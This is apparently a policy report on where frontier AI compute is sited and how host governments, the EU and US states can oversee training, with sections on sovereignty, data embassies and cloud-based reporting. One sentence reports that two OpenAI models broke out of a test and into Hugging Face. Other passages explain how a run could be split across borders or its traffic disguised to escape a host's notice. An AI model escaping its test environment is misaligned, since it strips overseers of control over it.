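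Local governments control zoning and often property tax. In Ohio, Pike County (2026) has published draft terms under which each building at the Portsmouth campus would pay no property tax for 15 years. In exchange, SB Energy would pay local schools and governments $1.5 billion if it built all 17 planned buildings. The county was still asking for public comments on 18 November. The county has little say over whether the federal government leases out its own land, but it can affect the project's cost.

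### The November 2026 ballot measures

In April 2026, Port Washington, Wisconsin, held what was apparently the first American municipal vote on data centres (Katzenberger, 2026, *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America’s first anti-data center referendum*). Residents won the right to vote on future tax incentives, which is weaker than a right to refuse a data centre.

By November there were 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centres lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Voters were worried about electricity costs, local control and the speed of expansion (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*).

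Ohio had 21 of the measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists five Ohio communities that banned data centres outright and four that banned those using more than 25 MW. The 25 MW cap is close to a ban on frontier training. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, a 25 MW site would need more than a year and a half to complete the 10²⁷-operation run from the earlier example.

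Many of the measures can block less than that. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) examined, before the election, 38 measures scheduled for 2026 and found that nine were only advisory. The other 29 would change or decide laws, zoning or development agreements. Even a binding ban applies only within the town, so a company can try the next county, and the state legislature can usually override the ban. Local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own land, although its effect on a private tenant there is less settled.

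The 40 defeats also exaggerate the opposition somewhat, because most of the measures reached the ballot through citizens' petitions, which people organise where they are already angry. But opposition extends beyond those towns. In an August survey cited by Cook, about three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area, a sharp rise in four months. Campaigners in Ohio have proposed a statewide ban on sites of 25 MW or more. That would matter much more than the local votes and could affect the private land around Portsmouth, depending on how it applied to projects already under way.

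### Does opposition at home push compute abroad?

There is little direct evidence that the United States influences where its own AI data centres go. Levy (2026) reports in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* that local opposition has disrupted the plans of the world's richest companies. But a company can move a disrupted plan to another state more easily than to another country, because it keeps the same suppliers and doesn't have to think about export controls.

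The timing doesn't fit well either. The Abu Dhabi campus was public in May 2025, almost a year before the vote in Port Washington, and the reasons for it were Emirati money, quick access to power and American diplomacy. GSFM reports that American data centre capacity more than tripled in the year to July 2026, which would be strange if companies were leaving, but its implausible 93% figure makes it weak evidence.

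The clearer response to opposition so far has come from the federal government. *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a summary of press coverage by the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes the use of federal land as partly an attempt to overcome local resistance. The attempt hasn't entirely worked, as El Paso residents still objected to the Fort Bliss data centre's location, environmental effects and security, and Escobar (2026) passed on their objections in *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*.

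Opposition could still push compute abroad if whole states, especially those with spare power, closed to large data centres. American cloud companies can now send chips to the UAE without a licence, so building abroad is more realistic than it was in 2025, although the Iranian strikes have made the Gulf riskier. Any such shift would be slow to appear in the figures, because a large project that lost its American site in November 2026 would probably not have opened until late 2028 anyway.

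## Does location matter if the operator and the chips are foreign?

Location still matters when the operator and the chips are foreign, but it gives the host state only limited power. The host can shut down or seize a data centre on its soil, but it usually needs foreign help to run the machines, find out what they are computing or replace them as they age.

The case that location matters starts with the fact that a data centre can't move and needs an enormous amount of electricity. The host country can send in inspectors, freeze the equipment through its courts and have its utility cut the power. A foreign government that objects can pressure the company's headquarters but can't easily protect the servers. The operator will also put up with some very unwelcome local laws before it abandons the roughly $26 billion of servers and networking at a gigawatt site. OECD's *The geography of AI compute*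 makes the milder argument that physical jurisdiction lets governments enforce standards and manage access.

The opposing argument is that sending in the police would give the host little control over the AI. The operator has the passwords, the encryption keys and the customer list, may manage the site from another continent, and answers to its own government. Whoever runs the hub of a network can watch what passes through it and cut others off from it. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Compute Hierarchy* calls these the "panopticon effect" and the "chokepoint effect", terms it borrows from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A chip supplier can likewise cut the site off when it needs new hardware. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that a host country may be able to use its own leverage, such as cheap energy, only once, because providers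 will then diversify away from it.

### Counting sovereignty at three levels

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) splits the question into three: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, where the companies that own the data centres are from, and where the chip suppliers are from. The study covers nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, these were Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe.

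The researchers used the providers' websites and customer interfaces to record which AI chips were available in each "cloud region", a cluster of large, interconnected data centres. They found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips.

| Level | What a country needs | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | A cloud region with AI chips | 33 countries, 24 of them with chips suited to training |
| Provider | A domestic company running such a region at home | The United States, China and a handful of European countries |
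| Chip maker | Chips from a domestic supplier | The United States and China |

The chip-maker result comes from Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a summary of the study. The summary also gives the American share of the world's AI accelerators as over 95%.

The fall from 33 countries to two comes from a crude method, which records whether a type of chip is available in a place but not how many there are. A region with a few hundred chips therefore counts the same as one with 100,000. The method also leaves out private sites such as Colossus 2 and any cloud company outside the nine. The UAE, for example, doesn't qualify at the provider level even though G42 runs its own cloud. The researchers acknowledge that smaller local providers may add meaningful capacity. Taiwan manufactures most of the chips, so even the United States depends on foreign factories.

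*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* gets closer to measuring size by weighting data centres by investment. American companies operate only 18% of the projects it found outside the United States, but these account for 48% of the money, and 56% for projects with AI uses. Its estimate of American legal reach adds the 54% of world capacity on US soil to 48% of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

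So the US government might have some legal power over about three-quarters of the world's compute. The figure could be too low, because the researchers couldn't identify the operator for 36% of the investment, or too high, because they had little data on China. They also stopped collecting data in 2024, before the Gulf deals.

Projects that governments call sovereign are not much more independent. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the American think tank CNAS, tracks 185 of them. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve a US company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026, but this may mean either that projects are becoming more independent or only that they are disclosing less.

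### What the CLOUD Act compels

The CLOUD Act, a US law passed in March 2018, is the best-known example of a law that gives a government access to data through the company that handles it. With a warrant or subpoena, US authorities can make an American provider hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Keeping data in Europe therefore doesn't protect it from US authorities if an American company can retrieve it.

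At a French Senate inquiry into public procurement in June 2025, a senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. Carniaux could not, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. The question concerned data that Microsoft receives from UGAP, which buys services for French schools and town halls, heise online's *Not sovereign* reports. *Microsoft admits it 'cannot guarantee' data sovereignty* (Kunert, 2025) describes a US demand for data as unlikely, but Microsoft would have to comply if one came.

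The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, one of the projects in the CNAS index, has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and serves the emirate's government. Its backers stress that sensitive data won't leave the emirate, but Oracle operates the cloud, and the reach of a US warrant to Oracle would not depend on where the data was stored.

The Act compels a company to disclose data, though, and doesn't give the US government the right to use the chips or shut down a service. It also covers only data the provider controls. S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* stresses encryption and key management because a provider without the keys can only hand over unreadable files. Encryption protects stored records better than it protects AI, because chips normally have to decrypt a model to train or run it. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping data encrypted everywhere outside a protected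 part of the processor.

China has a comparable law. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* notes that the National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese companies to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad. It argues that the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would shield sensitive work from both countries' laws, but at a higher cost and with some near-term loss of capability.

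### When a supplier withdraws

Losing access to a foreign operator's service can do more immediate damage than a demand for data. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and Khan later lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had suspended services to the court itself.

In a clearer case in India that July, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the company. India had imposed none. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Being in India didn't prevent the suspension, but it gave Nayara a local court in which to challenge it.

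In June 2026, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US export control order forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5* explains that Anthropic could not reliably screen users by nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

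That order applied to models and did not affect the chips that ran them. But a country that had built a data centre mainly to use those models would have lost access to them, however many chips it hosted. It could have switched to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, so a host has good reason to keep some engineers who can run one.

### How long would the chips keep running?

If the operator leaves, work can stop within minutes because customers reach the machines through the operator's control software. Without it, they can't start jobs or retrieve results. The chips would be undamaged, so another competent company could eventually put them back to work.

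If only the chip supplier leaves, the data centre could probably run for years. Installed drivers mostly keep working without updates, although security holes accumulate and new models may need newer software. The hardware also fails slowly. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost 1.3% of them, or about 9% a year. At that rate, three-quarters would still work after three years. The real share should be higher, because many such faults need only a restart or a repair.

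The site would fall behind the frontier much sooner. If frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a site that can complete a leading developer's training run in three months today would need 15 months for the equivalent run a year from now, and more than six years for a run two years from now. It would still be useful for running existing models.

This makes a chip cut-off a poor way to stop something that is happening now, but it works better as a threat to a customer that wants to expand. *Nvidia in the Gulf* (Powers, 2026) describes secret negotiations in which the Biden administration's Commerce Department persuaded G42 to remove Huawei chips from its data centres and sell its stakes in Chinese technology companies. No American law required an Emirati company to do that. G42's break with China was only partial, because its stake in ByteDance went to Lunate, another of Sheikh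 Tahnoun's firms.

### Data embassies

A data embassy holds one country's data in a data centre in another country, with the aim of keeping that data under the first country's law.

After large cyberattacks in 2007, Estonia pioneered the idea of keeping state data at a protected site abroad. In 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg to keep government data and essential registers there, and Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026). Estonia's agreement is a treaty that gives the site protections like those of a diplomatic mission. Bahrain instead uses a domestic law that lets foreign law apply to approved cloud environments. A domestic law is quicker to arrange, but Bahrain could presumably repeal it without the other country's consent.

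Saudi Arabia put a draft Global AI Hub Law out for consultation in April 2025, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). Under the draft, a "private hub" would operate exclusively under the guest country's law. In an "extended hub", an operator or its users could choose to work under that law. A "virtual hub" would be a shared environment where foreign workloads came under foreign legal authority. The World Economic Forum still described the law as a draft in May 2026.

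Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that some analysts expected the law to help Saudi Arabia obtain controlled chips. The law might reassure Washington, but US export rules depend on the destination and the end user, and a Saudi statute can't waive them. According to EnterpriseAM, American officials discussed data embassies with Abu Dhabi and Riyadh in 2025 among measures to keep chips from reaching China and to keep Chinese companies out of American-linked data centres.

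*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Oracle was offering "digital embassies" while expanding in both countries. A company can sell isolation and encryption under that name, but only the host state can grant immunity from its own law. There appears to be no working data embassy for large-scale AI training.

Even a full treaty would be less useful for AI compute than for government records. If Luxembourg's power failed, Estonia would still have its original data at home. A developer with chips in Luxembourg couldn't use them, even if a treaty gave it immunity from local law.

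### A worked case: Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE combines nearly every kind of divided control, with an Emirati builder (G42), American operators (OpenAI and Oracle) and Nvidia chips. G42 probably owns at least some of the chips, because Powers links G42's November 2025 export clearance to this project. The companies don't appear to have published their operating contract, so each party's powers in the table are inferred from its role.

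| Action | Oracle and OpenAI | UAE government and G42 | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a job | Can do so at once through the control software | The state can order it, or cut the power | Can order the American companies to do it |
| Copy model weights | OpenAI has its own; Oracle could copy a customer's if it had the keys | The state can demand them or seize the disks, but needs the keys | Could seek them from either company with a warrant |
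| Read logs | See them as part of running the site | G42 can probably see power and cooling data; the state can demand the rest | Can demand them with a warrant or subpoena |
| Stop expansion | Can refuse to rent or run more capacity | Can refuse land, power or money | Can restrict new chips |

The UAE could halt a job by cutting the site's power, but this would stop every job there, possibly including services for its own ministries, and backup generators might delay the effect. Training runs also save their progress regularly, so OpenAI would probably lose only hours of work if it kept copies elsewhere. The US government could be more selective, but it can't stop a job itself, and Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch. It would have to order Oracle and OpenAI to stop the job, and they would almost certainly obey, as Anthropic did in June.

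Location may matter most for model weights, because stealing them doesn't require a court order. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of LongCat-2.0 takes up 1.6 terabytes and fits on a single ordinary drive. Encryption and restricted access make copying much harder, but the host country's intelligence service would find it easier to place or recruit an insider in Abu Dhabi than in Texas. A foreign operator doesn't remove that risk, especially if local staff maintain the building.

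The American and Emirati governments have more equal access to logs, because the operators know which customer is using which machines and either government could ask them for that information. An Emirati demand might conflict with American law or with a customer's contract, and the companies would then have to weigh the risks of defying each government.

Washington could block expansion by withholding chips from the main partners, but it would probably have to reverse its July rule first. The UAE's veto over expansion is at least as strong, because nobody can build the next phase without its land and electricity.

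If relations broke down completely, the UAE could seize the site. The site's first 200 MW would hold about 180,000 H100-equivalents if G42 filled it with Nvidia's newest chips. G42 already runs a cloud, so its engineers could probably wipe the machines, install their own software and have much of the site working again within months. If the encryption held, they would not get OpenAI's models, but they could run or train open-weight models for several years.

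The UAE would lose the rest of the campus. Those 200 MW are only 4% of the planned 5 GW, and the UAE would struggle to fill the other 96% without American chips. That gives Washington strong leverage over the UAE for now, but it would have much less over a host that already had all the compute it wanted.

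## Can a host government oversee frontier training on its territory?

A host government can usually stop frontier training on its territory, but it can't easily find out what a developer is training there. Most of the rules that would help it find out apply to the developer or to the sale of the finished model, whichever country the chips are in. The EU has under 5% of the world's compute but the most detailed legal right to information about frontier models, while Tennessee, which hosts Colossus 2, has no comparable law.

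### Four aims of oversight

For a government, overseeing training could mean knowing that a large run is under way, knowing what the developer is training, setting conditions, or stopping the run.

A host government can use grid and planning records to identify which sites have enough power for a large training run. The 10²⁷-operation run from the earlier example needs between 165 and 650 MW for three months, depending on the chips. But a site that serves a popular chatbot can draw just as much power, so the government also needs the operator to explain how customers are using the machines.

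Hosting helps a government much less in finding out what the model can do. The government can't tell from electricity use whether a model is good at biology or accounting, and even the developer doesn't know exactly what a model can do until it has tested it. The government needs the developer's documents and access to the model, which it can demand from any company within its legal reach, even if the chips are abroad.

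A host government can write conditions into a permit, a lease or a subsidy. It has little bargaining power before construction, when the company can still go elsewhere, and much more once the company has installed billions of dollars of equipment. The economist Raymond Vernon called the same shift in mining and oil the "obsolescing bargain". However, the AI developer is often a tenant. Anthropic can leave SpaceXAI's data centres on 90 days' notice, so Tennessee has more leverage over SpaceXAI, which owns Colossus 2, than over Anthropic, which is one of the companies that use it.

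Control of territory helps a host government most when it wants to stop a training run, because it can cut the power. But the developer can resume elsewhere from its last saved copy. For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, that copy would be roughly 20 terabytes, including the extra numbers that training needs, and would take about half an hour to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. To do more than delay the run, the host needs help from the developer's home government or from the other countries where the developer could find enough chips.

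### Laws that follow the developer

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a hundredth of the example run, and about 3,200 H100s could reach it in three months at 16-bit precision. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

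These duties apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission also expects developers to estimate their training compute before the main run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, stating the number of operations and how it estimated them. The guidelines don't list the location of the chips among the details the developer should give. The Commission could therefore learn of a training run in Texas before the Texan authorities do, without knowing where the run is taking place.

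This early warning is limited because the guidelines are not binding and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research before release. A developer could argue that it owes no notice until it plans a European launch. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A company that kept a powerful model only for its own research would probably fall outside the rules.

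California, New York and Illinois also regulate developers. Their laws borrow heavily from one another, and California and New York both set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which is higher than the EU's.

| Law | Who must comply | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone placing a model above 10²⁵ operations on the EU market | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
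| California SB 53 | Developers that train, or start training, above 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 | Public safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations whose models are available in New York | January 2027 | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Large frontier developers | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Similar to California, with a yearly independent audit |
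| China's generative AI measures | Companies offering services to the Chinese public | August 2023 | Security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion |

The Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer by how much compute it uses or intends to use, and does not mention where the machines are. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This gives California some information about unreleased models, which the EU rules may miss.

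New York comes closer to regulating activity on its own territory. A large developer must file a statement before "developing, deploying, or operating" a frontier model even partly in the state, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not individual training runs, and the developer must renew it only every two years or when something important changes. A company that only hosts someone else's model is not a frontier developer, so a cloud company renting out a data centre in New York would have no obligations under this law.

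Under the incident-reporting laws in California and New York, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy a model from a data centre in either state, and the developer might not have to report it under these laws until someone was hurt.

Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit of developers' compliance every year, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to do so. The audits start a year after the rest of the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can look inside the company, which a state energy department could not do, but the audit covers compliance with the law and might not examine a training run in progress.

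AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this emphasis on transparency on the grounds that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The argument is reasonable, but none of these laws requires a developer to get a state's permission before training. The laws also come from states with little of the hardware, while Memphis, Abilene, New Carlisle, Wisconsin and Louisiana all have large campuses. California has influence because many developers have their headquarters there, and New York has influence because few developers would want to give up its market.

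The federal government has mostly relied on cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). But participation is voluntary, and the government gets no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Officials finalised the testing framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

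Congress may replace both approaches. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Even this bill would mainly give the federal government control over models, with no special role for the state or county that hosts the data centre.

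China's generative AI measures also apply when a company offers a service to the public. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must register it with the internet regulator after an assessment that focuses on training data and forbidden content. ByteDance therefore has to register a chatbot it offers in China even if it trained the model in Malaysia. The measures exempt research and development that has not led to a public service, so a company that trains a model in Inner Mongolia for its own use doesn't have to register it under them.

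### Can the EU enforce its rules?

The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, got its main powers on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines. It can also have a model withdrawn from the European market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and notes that refusing a request for information is an offence in its own right.

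The Office used these powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, which may be its most realistic way to learn of a training run that a developer has failed to declare.

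The Office's capacity is modest, though. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In July, before the powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, 高 reports. The episode shows how dependent the EU was on what a developer chose to publish, but it isn't much evidence of how well the new powers work, because the Office couldn't yet compel OpenAI to answer questions.

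Market access gives the EU leverage over companies that want European customers. That leverage is weak against a developer willing to postpone its European launch, and the AI Act has no clear mechanism for halting a training run before there is a product to withdraw.

### What applies to the site itself?

Rules for data centres are mostly about energy. Since 2024 the EU has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, which includes every site big enough for frontier training, to report yearly on their electricity and water use, waste heat, renewable energy and data traffic. But operators report in May for the previous calendar year, so a training run that lasted from January to March could have ended more than 13 months before its electricity use appeared in the database. Even then, it would appear only as part of an annual total. The operator doesn't have to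 name its customers or describe their work.

In the United States, President Biden's AI order of October 2023 called for companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision. It also required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

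In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement lost its legal basis when Trump revoked the Biden order. The identification requirement rests on an order from Trump's first term, so the department could still adopt it. Neither requirement would have given the government information about an American developer's training runs.

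Conditions in contracts can be more specific. The Biden administration's plan for leasing federal land would have required bidders to describe the training they intended to do, but Trump dropped the plan. A public body is to monitor the types of users at each EU gigafactory. Chip licences can also require reports, as G42's did in 2025, but those reports go to the US government, not to the host government in Abu Dhabi. A host that wants the same information has to ask for it separately, preferably before it grants the land and the grid connection.

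### Regulating through the cloud provider

A more ambitious approach would have cloud companies supply information to governments. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) compare what providers already know with what a regulator needs. They propose that providers protect customers' models from theft, keep records of large users, check whether customers follow the rules, and cut off those who break them.

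A provider normally knows who pays the bill, which chips the customer has, how many, and for how long. It can use this information to calculate the most computing the customer could have done, by setting utilisation to 100% in the earlier formula for training compute. Suppose a customer rents 50,000 H100s for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the chips could perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. At a typical 40% utilisation, the real total would be about 1.0 × 10²⁶, almost exactly at the Californian threshold. The provider therefore can't be sure whether the customer has crossed the threshold, but it can easily tell that someone should check.

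The provider also has clues about what kind of work the customer is running. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, tends to keep thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular bursts of traffic between them and little traffic to the outside. Inference constantly exchanges data with users, and its activity usually follows their daily routine. Heim and colleagues argue that these measurements can distinguish large-scale training from inference without anyone reading the customer's code or data.

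The distinction between training and inference has become less reliable since 2024. In reinforcement learning, which now takes up a large part of training, the model generates enormous numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well. Generating those answers looks a lot like inference. A customer who wanted to hide a run could also add artificial traffic or make the chips' workload less regular, though this would slow the run somewhat. Even if the host correctly identified a run as training, it would not know from that whether the model was dangerous.

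The obvious objection to a reporting duty is that it could expose customers' plans to officials or rivals. Companies put valuable secrets on rented machines because they trust the provider not to look, and they might move to a country without such a duty. Heim and colleagues reply that providers already collect most of the necessary information for billing and maintenance. Only customers above a high threshold would be affected, and their data and models could stay private.

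This reply is convincing when the provider only has to report, for example, that a named customer used 50,000 chips for two months. It is less convincing for the checking and enforcing roles, because a provider must know more about the model to decide whether a customer broke a safety rule. How convincing it is also depends on the host. American developers might accept such reports to a US agency but would worry about giving the same information to the UAE, whose national security adviser controls a competing AI company. A fixed threshold would also cover more customers each year as computing gets cheaper.

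The proposal's bigger weakness is that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train models in their own data centres, so there is no independent provider to act as an intermediary. The proposal works better for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their capacity, but a provider with one very large tenant may hesitate to cut it off. Governments would also have to pool reports from different providers, since a customer could otherwise stay below the threshold at each of them.

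### Training across several sites

Developers already split training between data centres. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several sites, according to its 2023 technical report. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had pretrained GPT-4.5 in multiple data centres at once. Later that year Microsoft linked its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to another in Atlanta with a dedicated fibre network, so customers could run one job across both. The American sites that these companies have identified are all under one national government, and no leading developer appears to have announced a frontier pretraining run that crossed a border.

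The main technical obstacle is communication between sites. In ordinary training, the chips combine their adjustments to the model after every step. For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, two sites would have to send each other 3.2 terabytes after each step. If a step took ten seconds, the link would have to carry about 2.6 terabits a second in each direction. Such a link is possible between purpose-built campuses but expensive over long distances.

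In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way around this, called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. If they exchanged results every 500 steps, the same two sites would need only about 5 gigabits a second, which an ordinary commercial connection can provide. The original tests used small models, and the method can make training somewhat less efficient.

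Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines spread over three continents. Training on a trillion units of text took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, about one eight-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. So training across borders works, but the public evidence comes from runs far below frontier scale. A large developer with good engineers and private fibre could presumably do much better than a start-up using borrowed machines.

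Splitting a training run across sites makes it harder for a host government to oversee. The Biden order's definition of a reportable cluster covered only machines in a single data centre, so two linked sites with 60,000 H100s each would not have qualified. If a developer divided the example run equally between ten countries and used 8-bit arithmetic, each country would host about 16,000 H100-equivalents drawing a little over 20 MW. A data centre of that size is fairly ordinary, so the host government would have little reason to suspect that it was part of a frontier run.

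Each host would also lose much of its power to stop the run. Suppose a developer trains at five equal sites for 90 days and one government cuts the power halfway through. If the developer can redistribute the work but has no spare chips, the remaining 45 days of training would take about 56 days at 80% capacity, delaying the model by about 11 days.

Laws that apply to developers work better when training is split between countries. The EU and California both count the total compute that goes into a model towards their thresholds, and California explicitly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer therefore can't avoid either threshold by pretraining a model in one country and finishing it in another. But the regulator has to rely on the developer's own total unless the governments that host the sites share their records.

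### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, a step that a cautious host government might have wanted to take. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in the follow-up to a September essay that had called for slower AI development, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

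Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and better protection of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei said there had been no incident and called the pretraining delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment.

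Anthropic could decide to delay the run because it knew when the run was due to start, how good its security was and how far it trusted its methods. A host state would have known none of this from the outside. It probably couldn't have detected the delay either, because the site would have kept drawing about as much power as before. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for SpaceXAI's capacity alone, so it has a strong incentive to keep its chips busy with experiments and customers' requests while it waits.

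The public found out on the last day of the month when the run had been due to begin. If the company had decided to start early instead, no American state law would have required it to announce the date. The European Commission might have received a notification, but has not said whether it did.

The case is some evidence that developers will make sacrifices for safety without being ordered to. But Anthropic set the standard, judged whether it had met it and can start the run whenever it likes. A company less interested in slowing down could have gone ahead on the same facts, and these frontier laws would have given the states hosting its data centres no legal ground to object.

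### How four governments compare

| Aim | China | UAE | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know that a large run is under way | Live data on how busy machines are; can question operators and developers | Power data through G42; would have to ask OpenAI and Oracle about workloads | Notification by developers that plan to sell in the EU, wherever they train | No general federal reporting duty since January 2025; can ask domestic companies |
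| Know what the developer is training | Registration before a public launch, with a focus on content | Depends on what foreign developers disclose | Documents and access to models | Voluntary federal testing; reports to some states |
| Set conditions | Approval of large projects, chip rules, service registration | Land, power and contracts | AI Act duties; extra terms at gigafactories | State laws on developers; federal leases; chip licences for sites abroad |
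| Stop it | Can order companies to stop, and owns many operators | Can cut the power, at the cost of its relations with Washington | Can withdraw a model from the market; no clear power over the run itself | Has used export controls to suspend access to models; no clear general power over training |

Of the four, China probably has the most control over training at home, because the government has authority over the sites, owns many of the operators and has influence over the developers. It has less control over Chinese companies' training runs in Southeast Asia, but it can still pressure their headquarters.

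The UAE is the clearest case of a host that could interrupt frontier training more easily than it could understand it. It appears to have no law specifically on frontier training, and its main partners are subject to another government. It could ask for reports on large runs as a condition of the next phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, when OpenAI and Oracle will want more land and electricity. The United States, by contrast, has nearly all the companies and much of the hardware under its jurisdiction, but has chosen to leave most federal arrangements voluntary.

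## Do siting choices make export controls easier or harder to enforce?

Export controls are easier to enforce when a few known operators keep their chips on large campuses than when many small companies spread them over several countries. But concentration helps mainly against smuggling. It helps less when a barred customer rents chips remotely, and hardly at all when a developer wants to transfer a finished model to its home country.

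US export law covers chips that Taiwanese factories make and Malaysian companies buy, because the law extends to foreign products that depend on American technology. BIS kept this worldwide reach when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

### Who needs a licence now?

Whether an exporter needs a licence can depend on the chip, the destination, the buyer, where the buyer is headquartered and, since November, the data centre's customers.

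For chips, BIS mainly uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is about 15,800.

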